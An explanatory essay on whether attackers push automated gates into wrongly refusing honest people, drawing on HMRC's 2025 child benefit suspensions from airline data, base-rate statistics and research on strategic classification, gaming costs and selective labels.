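# Do attackers push automated gatekeepers into rejecting honest users?

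## What does it mean for an automated gate to reject an honest user?

An automated gate, or gatekeeper, is a system that admits, refuses or flags people, requests or actions. Banks use gates to screen card payments, welfare agencies use them to screen benefit claims, and AI companies use them to screen the questions people ask their models. All of these gates make mistakes, and sometimes they refuse or flag people who have done nothing wrong. One explanation is that attackers, such as fraudsters and hackers, keep finding ways through, so operators keep making the gates stricter and end up rejecting honest people.

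Sharna Vincent, who lives in the north east of England, had booked a family trip to Portugal for October 2023 but was too ill to go and spent eight weeks in hospital. On 15 October 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to say it had information that she had left the country and was stopping her child benefit, a weekly payment to families with children. She rang the helpline, explained, and mentioned that she had worked for the same company for 30 years. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, a report by the Belfast news site The Detail, says the call did not help. She compared the experience to being called the tooth fairy and having to prove she wasn't.

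*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes the computer match that led to the letter. HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which compared them with the passenger data that airlines submit before a flight. The Home Office sent back the details of everyone who seemed to have been outside the UK for 12 weeks or more. Because the data record an intention to fly, a cancelled trip can look like a departure. HMRC then stopped their payments immediately and asked for proof of residence, which affected 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. By late July 2026 it had found about 14,400 of them eligible and about 9,300 ineligible, according to a September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

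A system that flags people for staff to look at is a gate, even if staff make the final decision. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because staff made the suspensions, but a computer match had selected the people they looked at.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A gate contains a detector, which scores each case for signs of fraud, attack or misuse. The statisticians Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, call this a suspicion score and stress that a high one does not prove fraud. It marks a case as unusual, or as similar to past frauds, so that somebody can look more closely. A card company's score might rise sharply when a customer suddenly buys a lot of jewellery, which is easy to resell. The threshold is the score at which the gate switches from admitting to refusing. In HMRC's match, the score was the number of weeks a person seemed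 to have been away, and the threshold was 12.

A false positive is an honest case that the gate flags or refuses, and a false negative is a dishonest or harmful case that it lets through. "Positive" means "flagged", as in a medical test. Vincent was a false positive. A family that had moved to Spain and kept drawing the benefit without ever showing up in the match would be a false negative.

The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the gate flags. People often confuse it with precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are dishonest or harmful. A gate can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision if the base rate, the share of all cases that are dishonest or harmful, is low.

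HMRC's 2024 pilot shows the difference between a gate's false positive rate and its precision. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, HMRC investigated 4,183 matches. It found 2,245 of those people ineligible, so the base rate was at least 1.1%. It confirmed the other 1,938 as eligible or cleared them from payroll records. They made up about 1% of the honest claimants in the sample, which is the false positive rate. Precision was only 54%, meaning that nearly half of the matches were people entitled to the money. Before the wider rollout, HMRC had estimated that the exercise would wrongly catch less than 1% of recipients and place a "small additional administrational burden" on them. The benefit goes to 6.9 million families, so 1% is 69,000 families.

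All these figures are uncertain, because a count of false positives taken in the middle of a scandal can be well off in either direction. HMRC ended the payments of people who never replied, so the ineligible cases probably include some honest families. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Honest people also tended to clear their names first, so only 8% of the rollout's closed cases were ineligible in December 2025, compared with 41% by February 2026. Marks told the committee in January that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then revised this to around 60% in March.

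### Moving the threshold

If HMRC had lowered its threshold from 12 weeks to four, the match would have picked up more people who had really emigrated, but also families on a long summer visit to the grandparents. A threshold of a year would have excluded the summer visitors, but it would also have missed emigrants in their first eleven months abroad. Lowering the threshold tightens the gate, because a lower score is then enough for a refusal. Moving the threshold without changing the detector only trades one kind of error for the other. In a footnote to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Axelsson (1999) gives the extreme case of a detector that counts anything with a big red nose as a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

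Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the vertical axis is the share of dishonest cases that the gate catches, and each point on the curve is one possible threshold. The gate flags nobody at the bottom left and everybody at the top right. Random guessing would trace the straight diagonal between those corners. A useful detector's curve bows above the diagonal towards the top left corner, where a perfect gate would catch every fraud and flag no honest users. Changing the threshold moves the gate along its curve, but reducing both errors at once requires a better detector, which has a higher curve.

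A departure with no recorded return looks like an absence that never ends, so a higher threshold would probably not have cleared Vincent, but a second source of information might have. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system for signs that a flagged person was still working in Britain, and they dropped 527 matches on that basis. Among the people whose payments HMRC then stopped, precision was 61% instead of 54%. HMRC opened no enquiry into the 527, so some may have been emigrants, but the check plainly spared many honest people. It does not help the self-employed, who are not in the payroll system.

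HMRC dropped this check for the 2025 rollout and restored it in March 2026, when it also added ferry and rail records. Marks reported that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the rollout. This is an early figure because those cases came from a total of nearly 4,100 enquiries. The final share will be higher if honest people are again clearing their names first.

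An operator who reports fewer false alarms may have improved the detector or may be missing more attacks. Neither the false alarm rate nor the detection rate is enough by itself to show whether the detector improved. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a study of research on detecting computer intrusions, argues for linking both rates to the same detector, decision rule and test data.

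### When fraud is rare

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. Of the 59,000 claims it flags, 16% are fraudulent.

If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the gate stays the same, it flags 950 frauds and 49,950 honest people, and precision drops to about 2%. The last row of the table shows a base rate of 1% again but with a higher threshold, assuming the gate then catches 80% of frauds and flags 1% of honest claims.

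| Base rate | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

The higher threshold rejects 39,600 fewer honest people but accepts 1,500 more frauds. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which we can't determine from statistics.

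The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term of the denominator, which comes from honest users, dominates. Judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring b is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson's paper is the classic account of how it affects security systems. He imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be, and he expected a security officer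 who faced mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

Later work has mostly supported Axelsson's argument. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) built an artificial data set with one attack for every hundred harmless cases. The ROC curve looked excellent, but precision was too low for many practical uses. The curve can't show this problem because neither of its axes includes the base rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) tested a detector for "living off the land" attacks, which use a computer's own ordinary tools, on live commands from many clients. The test produced far more false positives than expected. The paper attributed the excess to the base rate and warned that reducing false positives risked missing more attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and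 a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimated that most machine-learning detectors of that time still wrongly flagged roughly one harmless event in a hundred.

The false positive rate is what matters to an honest person, and it is 5% in both of the first two rows of the table. Precision fell sharply between those rows although the gate did not change. Where fraud is rare, nine in ten flags can therefore be wrong even if nobody ever tightened the gate.

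### Attackers and people who make mistakes

An adaptive attacker learns what the gate looks for and changes behaviour to get past it. The American standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and knowledge matters most here. Bolton and Hand observed that criminals change their methods whenever they find out that a detection method is in place, which is why so little detail about fraud detection is published. New criminals who don't know about the old checks also keep arriving, so the old checks have to stay in place alongside the new ones. If each check flags a few honest people whom the others don't, the total number of honest people flagged can grow without anyone changing a threshold.

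Someone who makes an honest mistake does not adapt to the detector. HMRC finds that most fraud and error in child benefit arises because claimants have not reported a change, such as a teenager leaving school, a child moving to another household or the family going abroad. Some of these claimants are surely lying, and the official figures do not separate them from those who forgot. But a parent who forgot to report a move will look the same to the detector next year as this year. An attacker who had heard about the airline match could have left by ferry, which the match did not cover in 2025. Bolton and Hand treat detecting accidental errors as a different problem from detecting deliberate falsification. An agency that faces only mistakes can measure its detector's catch rate once and expect it to hold for a while, but if attackers adapt, the rate may be out of date within a year.

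### The claim as a chain

The claim that attackers push gates into rejecting honest users has four links:

1. Attackers adapt to the gate.
2. The gate misses more of them.
3. The people who run the gate tighten it, by moving the threshold or by widening what counts as suspicious.
4. The gate refuses more honest people.

Any of these steps can fail. Attackers may adapt and still get caught. Operators may accept the losses, since reducing fraud always takes effort and money, and a business may prefer to reduce it only partway. They may pay for a better detector and leave the threshold unchanged. If the detector separates honest from dishonest cases well, a stricter gate may reject mostly attackers.

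Scandals come to light at the fourth link, when many honest people make the same complaint. Their complaints are good evidence of a bad gate but reveal little about attackers, because honest people also get refused when the data are wrong, when their own habits change, or when an agency spends less on staff. Robodebt in Australia, Michigan's false fraud findings and the Dutch childcare benefits affair support the claim only if attackers had first adapted and got through.

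The child benefit case fails this test. HMRC tightened its gate between the pilot and the rollout. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check, mainly because experienced colleagues were unavailable and the check was too hard for the temporary workers who replaced them. The period covered by the match also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. This harmed honest families. HMRC later reinstated 5,327 suspended claimants based on payroll records that it could have checked before writing to them. So the third and fourth links held, but the National Audit Office attributed the trouble to staffing and weak oversight, and its account mentions no emigrants who had learned to evade the match.

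## Does theory predict that a gate tightens when attackers adapt?

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of how an institution should set a rule when it expects people to try to game it. In the best-known models the institution does best by tightening the rule, but under other assumptions it does best by loosening it. Even a stricter gate does not always reject more honest people.

### Anticipating the gaming

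*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the model that much later work builds on. In its example, a school picks pupils by the number of books in their home, which predicts success at school. But books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones, and the number then predicts much less.

The model is a game between Jury, the institution, and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule. Contestant sees it and can change their features, such as the number of books, at a cost both players know. Contestant makes a change whenever admission is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to sort people by their original features, so it works out how people would respond to each possible rule and publishes the one that leads to the fewest mistakes once they have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to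 a move and the other responds.

Hardt and colleagues assumed the rule was public because secrets leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. For this test, they assumed how much each change would hurt a spammer; removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. The rule that anticipated gaming beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and these assumptions were somewhat inaccurate.

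In this field's papers, "positive" means an accepted person, not a flagged one, so a "false positive" is an undeserving person who gets in. A high score also counts in an applicant's favour, not against them. The gate admits people who score at or above the threshold, so raising the threshold tightens the gate.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a numerical example. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve admission. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the benefit of admission, so people will climb two points but not three. If the institution sets the threshold at 50, people with 48 and 49 climb to 50 and get in. If it sets the threshold at 52, the climb is no longer worthwhile for them, and the institution admits everyone who deserves admission and no one else. The table applies the same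 assumptions to two more thresholds. Its entries are people's true scores.

| Threshold | Undeserving people who get in | Deserving people who pay to get in | Deserving people the gate refuses | Deserving people it refuses if they never game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48, 49 | none | none | none |
| 51 | 49 | 50 | none | 50 |
| 52 | none | 50, 51 | none | 50, 51 |
| 53 | none | 51, 52 | 50 | 50, 51, 52 |

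An institution that anticipates gaming would tighten its threshold to 52. People with a 50 or 51, who used to get in without gaming, can still get in, but only if they game the rule like everyone else. Someone with a 51 who regards gaming as cheating, or who has never heard of the new threshold, is rejected.

### What a higher threshold costs deserving people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that the pattern holds well beyond this example. They replace the score with an outcome likelihood, the probability that a person with given features is deserving:

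ℓ(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here x stands for the features, and Y is 1 for a deserving person and 0 for anyone else. For a loan, ℓ(x) would be the chance that the applicant repays. Institutional utility is the share of people whom the gate sorts correctly after they have gamed it. Social burden is the expected cost that deserving people must bear to get in:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | Y = 1 ], taking the minimum over all features x′ that the rule f accepts

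The cost of changing one's features from x to x′ is c(x, x′). Someone who already meets the rule has a burden of zero. The measure includes deserving people who would give up rather than change their features, because Milli and colleagues did not want the measure to depend on how people actually behave.

They assume that raising one's likelihood always costs something, that a longer climb costs more, and that lowering it is free. Any rule then works like a threshold on outcome likelihood, because people who game head for the cheapest point that the rule accepts. Without gaming, the most accurate threshold is 0.5, which admits everyone who is more likely than not to deserve it. Theorem 3.1 of the paper has two parts:

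- With gaming, institutional utility rises to a peak and then falls as the threshold goes up, and the peak, τ*, is at 0.5 or higher.
- Social burden never falls as the threshold rises. If two thresholds differ in utility, the higher one has a strictly greater burden.

The proof starts with a threshold of 0.5 that people can game. Everyone with a true likelihood of 0.5 or more gets in, along with some people below 0.5 who game their way in. Lowering the threshold can't help, because it would only add people from below 0.5, who probably don't deserve to get in. Raising it shuts out the weakest gamers first, which helps until the weakest person who can still get in has a true likelihood of exactly 0.5. That threshold is τ*. A higher one would shut out people who probably deserve to get in. Raising the threshold also can't reduce the burden, because every point above a higher threshold is also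 above a lower one, so reaching the higher one never takes less effort.

Among the thresholds worth considering, the most accurate one therefore also imposes the highest burden. Milli and colleagues think that an institution should often choose a threshold between 0.5 and τ*. In their example, disaster relief, gamed claims use up scarce aid, but the people who most need it are also the least able to spend time and money on looking eligible.

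They also applied the theory to 301,536 FICO credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on that scale for a loan at the prime rate. A borrower counted as deserving if they did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Among the borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers.

Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point of credit score costs a fixed amount and calculated the burden on each group at every threshold. The gap between black and white borrowers widened as the threshold rose, whatever cost per point they tried. This is because each one-point rise adds the cost of one point for every repayer below the threshold, and a larger share of black repayers are below it. When they assumed that points also cost black borrowers more, the gap grew faster. The study used real scores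 but made up the costs, and it did not observe anyone gaming. It is good evidence about who would bear more of the burden if lenders raised their thresholds, but it provides no evidence that gaming has led lenders to raise them.

### When attackers make a gate looser

In Milli and colleagues' model, a higher threshold discourages gaming because it is harder to reach. But some attackers improve their scores regardless of where the threshold is. For example, a fraud ring that buys better forged documents may use them at every institution it targets.

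Suppose that honest people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2, that attackers' scores follow one with mean 0, and that both have a variance of 1. The gate admits scores above t. Its expected cost per case is:

cost(t) = honest share × cost of refusing one × Φ(t − 2) + attackers' share × cost of admitting one × (1 − Φ(t))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below z. At the best threshold, a tiny increase in t does as much harm by refusing honest people as it does good by stopping attackers. Setting the derivative to zero and taking logarithms gives:

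t = midpoint of the two means + K/d

K = ln[(attackers' share × cost of admitting one) / (honest share × cost of refusing one)]

The gap between the means is d. K compares how much is at stake on each side. It is zero if attackers and honest people matter equally, positive if attackers matter more, and negative if honest people matter more. The gate refuses a share Φ(K/d − d/2) of honest people.

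If the attackers raise their mean from 0 to 1, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 and the midpoint rises from 1 to 1.5.

| K | Best threshold, before and after | Honest people refused, before and after | Attackers admitted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, then 2.5 | 30.9%, then 69.1% | 6.7%, then 6.7% |
| 0 | 1, then 1.5 | 15.9%, then 30.9% | 15.9%, then 30.9% |
| −1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 6.7%, then 6.7% | 30.9%, then 69.1% |
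| −2 | 0, then −0.5 | 2.3%, then 0.6% | 50.0%, then 93.3% |

When K is 1, the gate keeps out as many attackers as before, and the only effect of the attackers' improvement is that more honest people are rejected. When K is −2, the institution does better by dropping most of its screening. Fewer attackers now have very low scores, so a low score is weaker evidence that someone is an attacker, and rejecting people for it is no longer worth the harm.

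For this particular shift, the gate tightens only if K is above −1. If 1% of applicants are attackers, admitting an attacker must be at least 36 times as bad as refusing an honest person. An airport bomb scanner easily meets this condition, but a shop's refund desk probably doesn't. The formula includes only the losses the institution counts, which may leave out much of the harm to the people it refuses.

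The example's main weakness is that it takes the attackers' shift as given. Real attackers choose how much effort to put in, and they would put in less against a gate that lets nearly everyone through. A loose gate would also attract more of them. If the ratio of attackers to honest people grew about sevenfold, K would rise from −2 to 0, and the best gate would refuse 30.9% of honest people instead of 0.6%. So an institution could loosen its gate when attackers improve, then have to tighten it sharply once more attackers learn that it is loose.

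### When a burden becomes a refusal

Milli and colleagues define the threshold τ* so that, if everyone games as well as they can, the gate admits exactly the people it would have admitted at 0.5 without gaming. Under that condition, getting in may be more of a burden for those people, but they are not turned away. The theorem supports the idea that gaming leads to stricter thresholds, but concluding that stricter thresholds reject more honest people requires a further assumption about how those people differ from the gamers or about the limits of the rule.

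One such assumption is that many people do not respond optimally. According to Milli and colleagues, the computer scientist Michael Brückner and two co-authors argued in 2012 that this makes the Stackelberg threshold too conservative, since it guards against more gaming than happens. They preferred a Nash equilibrium, where the institution's rule is the best reply to the gaming that people do in response to it. In the example with scores from 1 to 100, with equal numbers of people at each score, both 51 and 52 are Nash thresholds. With a threshold of 51, people whose true scores are 49, 50 and 51 all show a score of 51. Two thirds of them deserve admission, so the institution has no reason to reject them. With a threshold of 50, only a third of the people showing a 50 would deserve admission, so the institution would want to reject them.

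Milli and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Nash thresholds form a range that ends at the Stackelberg threshold, τ*. A Nash threshold is therefore never stricter than τ* and never places a higher burden on deserving people. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually as people learn to game it. That knowledge takes time to spread. Self-published romance novelists, for instance, swapped tips about Amazon's recommendation system in private chat groups.

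This objection to the Stackelberg threshold seems right, and ignoring it hurts honest people most. If attackers game their scores and honest people don't, a threshold of 52 still keeps out the attackers, but it also refuses every honest person who scores 50 or 51.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) analysed what happens when some people can game a system more easily than others. They were thinking of social advantage, such as that of American families who can pay for test-preparation courses before college admissions. But their model also fits a mixture of attackers and honest people, because a person who would never doctor a form behaves just like one who finds doctoring it too difficult. In the model, the institution has to publish a single rule for both groups.

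Hu and colleagues proved that any threshold worth choosing wrongly admits only members of the advantaged group and wrongly refuses only members of the disadvantaged group. Suppose that raising a score by one point costs disadvantaged people the full value of admission, so they never do it, while advantaged people can raise theirs by two points. A threshold of 52 sorts the advantaged group perfectly but refuses qualified disadvantaged people with 50 and 51. A threshold of 50 sorts the disadvantaged group perfectly but admits unqualified advantaged people with 48 and 49. A threshold of 51 wrongly admits advantaged people with 49 and wrongly refuses disadvantaged people with 50. Hu and colleagues extended the result to rules that combine several features, as long as the cost of gaming is linear.

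The theorem does not determine which of these thresholds an institution will choose. When groups are equal in size, scores are evenly spread, errors are equally bad and costs are always proportionally higher for one group, the choice depends on the shape of the costs. The institution picks the strictest threshold in the range if each extra point costs more than the last, and the most lenient if each costs less.

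Helping disadvantaged people to keep up can leave them worse off. Suppose that they are the larger group, so the institution has set its cutoff at 50 to avoid refusing them. A subsidy that lets them raise their scores as easily as everyone else would allow the institution to move the cutoff to 52 and make no mistakes. People in both groups with 50 and 51, who used to get in without effort, would now have to raise their scores. Advantaged people with 48 and 49 would lose their places. Only the institution would gain. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist in their model.

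A gate can also refuse deserving people when its rule is too simple for its task. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, generated artificial applicants with two features each. The true border between deserving and undeserving applicants was bent, but the institution could only draw a straight line. A line that ignored gaming sorted 62.9% of applicants correctly once they had gamed it, and its only mistakes were to admit undeserving people. A line that anticipated gaming sorted 88.4% correctly, and its only mistakes were to refuse deserving people. This is the pattern that the claim about gates describes. The result comes from a single artificial data set with simulated behaviour, so it shows that the pattern can happen but not how often it does.

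### Ways to respond without raising the threshold

An institution can also rely less on whatever people are gaming. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied decisions of degree, such as the size of a loan or the place of a website in search results. The decision-maker wants to match the decision to a person's natural level η, but sees only a signal x:

x = η + m × β × γ

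Here β is the weight the rule puts on the signal, γ is the person's skill at gaming, and m is how easy the signal is to manipulate. A higher β increases the benefit of gaming, so people inflate the signal more. Because people differ in skill, the extra inflation also makes the signal less informative about η.

In the simplest case, with m and both variances equal to 1 and no correlation between η and γ, the expected squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from using the signal too little, and the second is the damage from gaming. Someone who ignored gaming would choose a weight of 1 and have an error of 1. If they kept re-estimating the weight on fresh data, they would settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. At 0.68 the rule already makes the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost no information,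 but it reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably better.

Most of the improvement here comes from re-estimating, though Frankel and Kartik show that the extra step can help far more when the worst candidates are also the best at gaming. For that step, the decision-maker has to promise to stay at a weight of 0.59, and will be tempted to break the promise because the data people produce in response would justify a weight of 0.74. A bank with competitors can hardly keep that promise, because its rivals would use the information. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, also point out that playing down a useful signal hurts the honest applicants whom the signal would have helped.

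Random decisions can remove the reason to game. Braverman and Garg describe a population in which half the people have a score of 1 and do not deserve admission, and half have a score of 2 and do. Raising a score from 1 to 2 takes effort worth half the value of admission, and no higher score exists. A fixed threshold cannot separate the two groups, because if it is set at 2, everyone with a 1 raises their score and gets in. Suppose the institution instead admits everyone with a 2 and tosses a coin for everyone with a 1. Raising a score then improves a person's chance of admission by only a half, which is not enough to outweigh the effort, so people with a 1 have no reason to do it. The gate sorts 75% of people correctly instead of 50%, and all deserving people get in without extra effort.

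Braverman and Garg measured a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what deserving people spend on gaming. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of gaming, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game. In general, such a rule raises the chance of admission gradually around the border, so some deserving people near it will be rejected by chance. Laws may also require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, which a random rule can't guarantee. However, *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that once people behave strategically, fixed thresholds themselves violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

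A larger problem is that random rules are unstable. When nobody games the rule, scores are honest, and the institution could do better in the short run by switching to a sharp threshold. If people expect the switch, they start gaming. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one has this weakness, so such a rule works only if the institution can commit to keeping it.

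Partial secrecy works similarly. Hikri and Rosenfeld let the institution announce several possible rules without saying which one it would use. They assumed that people are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. With three rules on the list, accuracy in their test with the bent border rose from 88.4% to 99.2%, and deserving people faced a lower burden than under the single rule that anticipated gaming. In another simulated population, the burden fell at first as the list grew but then gradually rose again, so more secrecy was not always better for applicants.

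*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies gates that can also refer doubtful cases elsewhere, for example to a member of staff. An institution that uses this option well never does worse than one without it, because it can choose to refer nobody. In the paper's worked case, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and people above 0 deserve admission. If referring cases takes little effort and gaming takes a fair amount, the institution should refer everyone whose score is closer to 0 than the most that people would raise their scores by gaming. No undeserving person then gets in. Deserving people with low scores still have to raise them above the doubtful range to be sure of a place, but those who don't game get a second look instead of a refusal.

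*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either cheat or genuinely improve, as a student can cheat in an exam or study for it. Improving is harder but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates both responses sets a higher threshold, which leads more unqualified people to improve. Some qualified people with low scores still have to cheat to be accepted. Higher thresholds look better in this model than in Milli and colleagues', but the model suits exams and credit more than benefit fraud, because trying harder doesn't entitle anyone to child benefit.

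### Checking more people

Lenders and tax offices can also check what people tell them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti added random checks to the standard model. In their example, admission is worth 1, and an applicant can earn a real credential for 0.6 or lie about assets for 0.2. A liar who gets caught loses 2, made up of the admission and a penalty of 1. If the lender catches 5% of lies, the expected loss from lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the expected loss rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

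Checks also wrongly flag honest applicants. In a simpler case with the same payoffs, unqualified people can only lie or stay away, and a check flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches liars. Catching 40% of lies is then just enough to deter every liar, and it flags 4% of honest applicants. Doubling the rate would flag 8% of honest applicants without deterring anyone else. If checking gets intense enough, honest people may stop applying, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the over-penalization trap. They also found that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks.

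Their result holds only if liars are common enough to be worth deterring. If 80% of applicants are honest, catching 40% of lies raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to about 97%. If 99% are honest, the same checks lower it from 99% to 96%, because they flag more honest people than there were liars. A lender that cared only about accuracy would then do better not to check anyone.

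## Why might an institution tighten more than the threat justifies?

Some tightening does more good than harm. If attackers improve and each one who gets through does serious damage, the threshold that minimises total harm may reject more honest people than the old one did. An institution tightens too much when it goes past that threshold, because the added harm to honest people then outweighs the added harm it prevents.

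In the earlier example, honest people score 2 on average, attackers score 0, and the stakes are equal on both sides, so K is zero. At the best threshold, 1, the gate refuses 15.9% of honest people and admits 15.9% of attackers. If the institution counts only a tenth of the harm it does by refusing honest people, K rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, in its own calculation, and its threshold moves to 2.15. The gate then refuses 56% of honest people and admits 1.6% of attackers. Total harm rises by about 80%, although the attackers have not changed and the institution has calculated correctly.

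An institution that weighs both harms fairly can still overshoot if it doesn't know whom it is refusing or how many attackers there are.

### Who gets the blame

A bank that lets money launderers through can face large penalties, such as the roughly $3 billion that TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay American authorities. A bank that closes an honest customer's account usually loses only that customer's business, while the customer may have no way to receive wages or pay rent. If the bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities, the law often forbids it from telling the customer, who then can't rebut the suspicion. The bank seldom learns whether the suspicion was right, so a count of closed accounts doesn't show how many belonged to honest customers.

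Platforms face a similar imbalance over what their users post. Under American copyright law, a platform that promptly removes material after a valid complaint is protected from paying damages for it, and one that ignores the complaint can lose that protection. Leaving a post up is therefore riskier than removing it, even if the post is probably lawful. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work it had supposedly copied, and about 28% raised clear questions about their validity. These are rates for requests, not removals, and a doubtful request may still concern an unlawful copy, but a platform that removed everything on request would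 also remove everything targeted by mistake.

HMRC's child benefit checks show the same imbalance in a public body. The head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts two years running, partly because of fraud and error in child benefit. During the 2025 rollout, HMRC tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, but it had no direct measure of how claimants fared. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That averages about 22 pence for each of the roughly 14,400 families it eventually confirmed as eligible, on top of the benefit it owed them.

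HMRC was eventually blamed for suspending child benefit payments. BBC News' *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* featured Eve Craven, who lost her benefit after taking her son to New York for five days. MPs demanded answers, and HMRC apologised and changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. But the 2024 pilot had also suspended payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible, and HMRC concluded that the pilot had over-achieved against its objectives. Institutions seem to be blamed for false positives only when there are many victims and press coverage, whereas auditors look for fraud every year.

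### Why refusals leave so little evidence

An institution can find out what happened to the people it admitted, but it usually can't find out what would have happened to the people it refused if it had let them in. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. A label is the true outcome of a case, such as "fraudulent" or "honest", and the institution's decisions determine which cases get one.

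Suppose that a bank screens 10,000 card payments, of which 150 are fraudulent.

1. The gate refuses 500 payments. Of these, 100 are fraudulent and 400 are honest.
2. It lets through the other 9,500, including 50 frauds. The bank hears about these 50 because cardholders notice the missing money.
3. The 400 honest payments never take place, so nothing happens later to show that they were honest.
4. One in ten of those 400 customers complains and proves their case. The bank records 40 false positives.
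5. If the bank assumes that the other 460 refusals were correct, it calculates a precision of 92%. The true figure is 20%.
6. If it trains its next detector on these records, it labels 360 honest payments as fraud, and the detector learns to refuse payments like them.

The bank now sees a gate that misses 50 frauds and wrongly refuses only 40 customers, so tightening looks cheap.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied decisions such as bail. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. But lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and researchers can see how those defendants behave. A single automated gatekeeper with one threshold allows no such comparison unless its operator deliberately lets some flagged cases through.

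Benefit agencies can investigate the people they flag, but the result depends on how those people respond. In January 2026 HMRC still had about 5,600 open child benefit cases in which people had not answered its letters or calls, and according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), it deemed them to have left the country. If none of them ever replied, they make up about 60% of the 9,300 people whom HMRC finally counted as ineligible. Failing to reply is evidence that someone has left, because a family that has moved to Spain will probably not see a letter sent to its old address in Leeds. It is weaker evidence when the letter runs to 14 pages and asks 73 questions, as HMRC's letter about travel to most European countries did.

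Measured precision also depends on the standard of proof. By April 2026 precision in the rollout was 38%, down from 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributed the drop to its decision, midway through the rollout, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. If that is right, either some emigrants were wrongly cleared by phone or some honest families had failed the pilot's checks because of the paperwork. HMRC's figures don't show which, so even a careful pilot did not produce a reliable count of false positives.

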